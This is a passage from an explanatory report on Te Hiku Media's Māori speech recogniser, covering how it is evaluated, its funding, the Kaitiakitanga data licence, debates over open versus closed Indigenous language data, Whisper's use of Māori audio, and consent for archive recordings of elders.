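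Outsiders cannot easily check this because the station has not released Te Taumata, citing the sovereignty of the language community. Duncan and colleagues do not say whether any speakers in the test also appear in the training data, and such overlap would inflate the scores. Native Sound has only four speakers, so one unusually clear voice could also shift the result. The researchers acknowledge that the test leans towards the Māori spoken in the Far North. A WER of 10% is good evidence that the recogniser works on the archive it was built for, but weaker evidence that it would work for an elder from the East Coast.

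Accuracy figures in the press are even harder to interpret. Lee gives 92% for Māori and 82% for bilingual speech, without naming the test or defining accuracy. If accuracy means 100% minus WER, 92% would be a WER of 8%, a little better than the published 10%, but the two figures may come from different recordings or versions of the model. The most recent figure, "over 90% accuracy", is vaguer and comes from the description of a podcast interview, Something for the People's *Peter-Lucas Jones* (2025).

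### Trying it on other archives

Recordings from elsewhere would be a fairer test of how widely the recogniser works. *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test*, from the University of Auckland, describes a trial that the university's Archive of Māori and Pacific Sound set up with Te Hiku. Archive staff would run a sample of recordings through the software and compare the output with human transcripts. The sample was to include other dialects, recordings of varying quality, and traditional chants and songs, which differ greatly from interviews. The archive planned to share its findings with other libraries, archives and museums.

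The other way to reduce the northern bias is to train on more dialects. In December 2023 the public broadcaster RNZ signed an agreement on giving Te Hiku access to old Māori-language broadcasts for this purpose. Ngā Taonga looks after the broadcasts and also agreed to the terms. The partners announced the project the following September. According to RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024), this was the first time the broadcaster had opened its archive for developing AI. The terms include a review of whether the tools get better at recognising dialects and names that are no longer in use. Such names are hard for any recogniser because few of them will appear in its training data.

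### Papa Reo and its seven years of funding

Most of the work since DeepSpeech has been part of Papa Reo, the station's platform for language technology. In 2019 the government awarded it $13 million over seven years, according to RNZ's *Digital platform to ease access of te reo Māori for 21st century conversations* (2019). It was one of four data science programmes that shared $49 million, and the only one based outside a university. The plan was to start with Māori and New Zealand English, then add other Pacific languages, including Samoan and Hawaiian. There is some evidence that the Māori data can help with related languages. According to the Pulitzer Center feature, a Cook Islands researcher used it as a base and reached roughly 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of local recordings.

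The programme has also produced a synthetic Māori voice and Rongo, a phone app that gives learners feedback on their pronunciation. Mahelona led a separate two-year, $999,999 project to adapt the language tools for climate research. It was due to end around the start of October 2025, going by the dates in MBIE's *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika Smart Ideas funded projects*.

Papa Reo's grant began in 2020 and runs out in 2027. Under MBIE's *A new funding strategy for the science system*, a new body, Research Funding New Zealand, takes over from the ministry in 2026 and will decide on any new money from the same fund. The station owns its server and its models, so it would still have the recogniser if the grant ended. Salaries are the greater worry, especially those of the language specialists who transcribe the elders and who caught *haka mua*.

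## Who decides how the elders' voices are used

Te Hiku Media holds the recordings as guardian for its five tribes. In *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, the station's staff write that Māori data "will not be openly released". Anyone who wants to use it has to ask, and the station weighs the request under tikanga.

The same rule applies to people who work at the station. Jones told the Pulitzer Center that data scientists from outside the community must ask before trying anything, and that the station then applies "a decision-making framework based on our values and our principles". It has let some of them go because they "just want access to our data". Neither the framework nor a list of past decisions appears to be public, so it is hard to tell how strict the station is or which requests go to the trustees.

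Mahelona says the station took its protocols from the way Māori look after land. In *Rebooting AI for Māori Language Learning*, a podcast interview from Radical Imagination, he explained that people have a responsibility to land (he used the Hawaiian word *kuleana*) and do not necessarily own it. He conceded that in court the station would still have to claim copyright.

Mahelona opened that interview by saying that he was Hawaiian and that Māori should really be the ones to describe the injustices done to them. He added that the board had supported his speaking for the station. He runs the systems that hold the recordings, but he is not descended from the tribes that have authority over them.

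In his 2022 Te Hiku Media slides, Mahelona told people starting similar projects to ask whether they were in a position to make decisions affecting everyone in the group. The question is awkward for Te Hiku too, because although its trustees can reasonably speak for Far North elders, the volunteers who read sentences for Kōrero Māori came from many tribes. The station promised those volunteers that they would still own their recordings, which solves part of the problem.

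### What the Kaitiakitanga License requires

The station has written several versions of its Kaitiakitanga License, which together cover its data, the models trained on the data and the tools built from the models. If they covered only the data, a company could copy the speech recogniser without using the recordings.

An organisation that wants the data itself must agree to respect Māori values, stay within the consent given and pass any benefits back to the Māori people. The station's staff write that benefits go to the source of the data and towards the station's language mission.

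Three other versions of the license cover Te Hiku Media's tools. The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* is for developers who connect their own software to the station's models through an API (application programming interface). The *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* covers the online transcription tool, and the third covers Rongo, the pronunciation app.

| Tool | Guardian of the user's data | Main terms |
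|---|---|---|
| Papa Reo API | The user who submits it | No surveillance, tracking, mining of Māori data or building of Māori language collections |
| Kaituhi | The user who uploads it | No building of Māori datasets or language models |
| Rongo | Te Hiku, if the user chooses to share recordings | Te Hiku may use them to improve its models and for Māori-led research |

*How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) lists the API's prohibited uses. Developers must sign a legally binding agreement to avoid these uses before getting access.

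The Kaituhi terms could be a problem for other tribes. A tribe that uploads its own elders' recordings remains their guardian, but the licence, read literally, stops it from using Kaituhi's transcripts to train a speech recogniser for its own dialect. The tribe would have to ask Te Hiku for an exception, which Te Hiku might well grant.

None of the three tool licences sets a royalty or a percentage, so it is unclear how much a commercial user would owe. *The Esethu Framework* (2025), a later scheme for African language data, has more definite terms, under which research use and commercial use by African organisations are free and companies from elsewhere pay a fee. Its developers credit Karaitiana Taiuru's Māori data licences, rather than Te Hiku's, as an inspiration.

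Te Hiku calls its licence "a work in progress" and reserves the right to change it, which may put off businesses that need stable terms. The station hopes the licence will become an international example but forbids anyone to reuse the text without approval. It points readers to a guide to writing their own licence in Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022).

### Mahelona's case against open release

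Mahelona begins his argument with the punishment of children for speaking their own languages. Under the heading "Why we are angry", his slides describe how the United States suppressed Indigenous languages, and then how American companies now collect the same languages, package them and sell them back.

He gives examples of companies seeking Indigenous language data. In about 2018 a language technology company offered Indigenous speakers $45 to $90 an hour for voice recordings without specifying what it wanted them for, according to Mozilla's podcast episode *Lend Me Your Voice* (2023). Duolingo, the language-learning company, also sought Māori data for a product it could sell to Māori. Jones objected that the buyers were "the very people that beat that language out of our mouths". Duolingo never ran a Native School, so the description is loose, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because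 a company can profit unfairly from a loss that somebody else caused.

Mahelona argues that privileged groups may gain more from public goods, so publishing the recordings for everyone, instead of selling them to one company, could still be unfair. A small tribe and Google could both download an open archive, but only Google has the engineers and processors to make much use of it. If companies get the data, he wrote in his Te Hiku Media slides, "they will profit from it and we will have the privilege of being 'saved.'"

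He compares putting language data into Common Voice, Mozilla's open collection of recorded speech, with putting Indigenous artefacts into museums in the eighteenth century. The comparison is imperfect because a tribe that shares a copy of a recording still has the recording. The slide's phrase "tragedy of the commons" is imperfect for the same reason, since it normally refers to people using up a shared resource.

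A community can lose the chance to build something itself. Kathleen Siminyu, who works on Kiswahili for Common Voice, told Mozilla that African start-ups were finding it harder to raise money because investors believed OpenAI's Whisper had already solved the problem. She favours open data because it lets communities build for their own languages, but she was considering licences that would give local start-ups access and keep large companies out. Her account is second-hand and names no start-up, but it supports Mahelona's point better than the museums do.

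Mahelona also worries about surveillance, since software that understands a minority language can help a government or company monitor its speakers. Te Hiku's own recogniser carries the same risk, so the licence bans surveillance.

One could object that the station built its recognisers with open software from Mozilla and Nvidia but does not share its data openly in return. Mahelona calls the licence "affirmative action" for data and software, so he seems to accept that the exchange is unequal and to think it justified. The station does publish some of its work, including code for collecting parliamentary debates, which James, Shields and colleagues (2022) adapted in *The Development of a Labelled te reo Māori-English Bilingual Database*.

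### The same argument in Hawaiʻi

Hawaiian also has an archive of elders' recordings. In *Teaching Computers ʻŌlelo Hawaiʻi Prompts Debate on Data Sovereignty* (2021), Hiraishi reported that researchers had compiled about 400 recordings of native speakers from the 1970s and 1980s, and that transcribing them was slow. ʻŌiwi Parker Jones, an Oxford researcher working on Hawaiian speech recognition, did not want to give the data away for technology companies to profit from, and he wanted Hawaiians to be hired to run the programs.

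Te Hiku has since worked with Hawaiian language organisations on Lauleo, an app that asks people to read Hawaiian phrases aloud. About 1,200 people took part in a reading competition in February 2025, and the project gathered 413 hours of audio. The developers plan to use the recordings for transcription and a Hawaiian voice assistant. Mahelona told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that Native Hawaiians were the best people to do this work and that doing it together brought them closer, which is sometimes why "you have to do it the hard way". He wanted the tools to be used "for Hawaiians by Hawaiians".

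Keolu Fox, a Native Hawaiian genome scientist, told the newspaper that this was not enough, and that Hawaiians should also store the data themselves, in data centres on Indigenous land. Mahelona has been more flexible, and seems to care more about who controls access to the data than about who owns the data centre. In his 2022 slides, he recommends local servers where practical but also allows paid cloud services, including Amazon's. He advises against storing data at universities unless the community holds "the keys".

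Husband (2026) reports in *Digital Colonisation 2.0* that Māori experts in New Zealand, too, still warn that AI could become a new form of colonisation without stronger protections.

### Can anyone enforce the licence?

In April 2022 the Pulitzer Center reported that only Te Hiku had used the data licence and that there were doubts about whether it was enforceable. But by August, James and colleagues at the University of Auckland had put their own database of 66 million words under a Kaitiakitanga licence. This was hardly an independent test, because Jones and Mahelona were co-authors and the text came from public parliamentary debates.

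The tools have since gained more users. Mahelona told Radical Imagination that universities use the transcription tool and a Māori developer of children's language games uses the API. But no outside organisation appears to have received the elders' recordings under the licence, which would be a more important test than use of the tools.

On enforcement, *Power to the People?* (2022), a paper on participatory AI that discusses the Māori case, suggests that existing data sovereignty laws often give communities a say over later uses of their data. Kukutai is more convincing on New Zealand. She points out that the country has no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. She concludes that the best defence may be Māori communities themselves. The New Zealand Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* calls for Māori data sovereignty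 to be foundational to any national approach, but this is only a recommendation.

The station could presumably sue a developer who signed the API agreement and then broke it for breach of contract. If a company copied audio from the web without signing the agreement, the station would probably have to rely on copyright, perhaps in a foreign court, which would be expensive for a charity in Kaitāia.

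### What closed data costs

One objection to restricting access to data is that researchers cannot repeat an experiment without it. *Swivuriso* (2025), a paper on a South African speech dataset, describes open licences as essential for making the most of data, but warns that unrestricted openness can reinforce existing inequities. Mahelona has little patience with the scientific objection. In his slides, he writes that "our communities don't care" about word error rates, and quotes an unnamed researcher who defended releasing risky models and said that holding them back was "not a research mindset".

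This reply is weak because people in other regions have good reason to care whether the recogniser works on their grandparents' speech, and they can't find out from a test set that the station keeps private. A better answer is to let outsiders try the recogniser on recordings they already hold, as the University of Auckland planned to do with its sound archive. They could then check how well it works without the station releasing the elders' voices, although they couldn't repeat the training.

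Closed data can also shut out a people's own members. The station's staff acknowledge this danger, writing that data "cannot be kept as a relic in a museum". The online platform largely solves the problem for people who want to listen, but it does less for a Māori programmer who wants to build something with the recordings. In October 2023 the station said it would prioritise Indigenous communities and those supporting them but was too small to respond to every request, so even a sympathetic applicant may have to wait.

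Speech tools are harder to get onto phones than onto a website. Kevin Scannell, a computer scientist who works on Irish, told the Pulitzer Center that a good tool on a website is not the same as one in everybody's hand. The station can do some of this alone. Anyone can download its app, Rongo, from Apple's or Google's store, and the app processes speech on the phone, so the recordings stay there unless the user shares them. But a Māori voice assistant built into every iPhone would need Apple's cooperation. Jones expects to work with large companies eventually and wrote the data licence partly for that purpose. No such deal appears to be public.

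### Companies that did not ask

Meanwhile, companies have found Māori speech elsewhere. Chandran (2023) reports in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022 after training it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of te reo Māori. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) objected in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*. Their main questions, which the programmer Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, were where OpenAI got the data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to build something from the data and release the result.

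According to Mozilla, OpenAI has kept the sources of Whisper's training audio secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any of it came from iwi radio. In a thread titled *Māori language governance & removal* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user mmitchell proposed consulting Māori and retraining Whisper without their language. Another user replied that the request was posted on the page for an English-only version of the model.

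Mahelona told Mozilla that his first reaction to Whisper was that there might be "no point doing this anymore". Some of the station's data scientists found it "scarily good", but they were not fluent in Māori, and a language expert thought it was trash. The station then trained Whisper further on its own data, and the result beat its older recogniser. The improvement showed how valuable carefully collected recordings are, and how useful they would be to a company.

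His remaining fear was that the companies would catch up. He reasoned that they would need more Māori data to do it, which is a strong reason to keep the archive closed, but he probably overstated that need. The Cook Islands researcher who started from Te Hiku's data needed just tens of hours of local speech, so a company might make progress on Māori by using related languages. Refusing access may slow the companies down but is unlikely to stop them.

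### Elders who can no longer be asked

The Kōrero Māori volunteers knew they were helping to teach a computer. The elders who talked to Cissy Midtgard on the radio in the 1990s, many of whom are now dead, knew that people would be listening but could hardly have foreseen machine learning.

The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025) says Te Hiku's models are built only from material "contributed with full consent", and that contributors keep ownership. This describes the volunteers well, but it is less clear how it applies to the archive, since people who agreed to a radio interview did not necessarily agree to have their recordings used to train software.

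The station's own staff have been more careful, writing that any use should respect the mana (authority) of the people the data came from. They thank the elders for their voices and say that those who have died continue to "influence and guide us". Some elders supported the project, by backing new technology in 2013 or by reading phrases for the first recogniser, but they could not consent for everyone on the tapes.

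Individual consent may be the wrong standard. Kevin Shedlock, a Māori computer scientist, told The Spinoff that information about a family or tribe is inherently collective, and that individual ownership of data is "a very Pākehā" (European New Zealand) idea. If so, perhaps the tribes should decide. But tribal control is hard to reconcile with the promise that each contributor still owns their audio, and a family might disagree with its tribe.

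Te Hiku does not appear to have said whether it asks descendants before using a recording to train AI, or what it does if they disagree. Its data licence requires users to stay within the bounds of consent, but does not define those bounds for interviews recorded before anyone thought of training AI on them.

Other archives also have to make decisions for people who have died. Ngā Taonga, the national archive, uses a clearance process in which staff ask the guardians of Māori material what uses they are comfortable with, according to Waatea News' *Taonga Māori priority for digital archive* (2024). In the United States, the Passamaquoddy tribe has attached labels to wax-cylinder recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. Kukutai says these labels state a community's conditions for access and use but have no legal force.

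### The 2024 agreement on archive recordings

Te Hiku has also been on the other side of such a request. After RNZ agreed to open its old Māori broadcasts to the station, Ngā Taonga consulted Māori through an online meeting and direct conversations with individuals and tribes. The three organisations settled on four conditions, which RNZ published in September 2024:

- Nobody may make money from access to the recordings.
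- The material must already have been broadcast and have no restrictions on it.
- Te Hiku may not rebroadcast the recordings or reuse them in any form the parties have not agreed to.
- The parties will review the tools' accuracy, including on dialects and old names.

The first batch was a selection from *He Rerenga Kōrero*, a collection already open to the public. This was a cautious place to start, because nobody's private conversation would become training data. It matters more that Ngā Taonga consulted people before handing over the broadcasts, even though they were already public.

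The other two organisations also benefit. RNZ planned to use the Papa Reo API to make its audio easier to search. Ngā Taonga had already tried the transcription tool and found it useful for cataloguing and for families who ask for transcripts.

The ban on making money clearly stops Te Hiku from selling the recordings, but it is not obvious whether the station could charge a business for a speech recogniser trained on them. The conditions also do not cover what happens if a family later asks to withdraw a relative's voice. Te Hiku could easily delete the audio file, but removing its influence from a trained model would probably mean training the model again.
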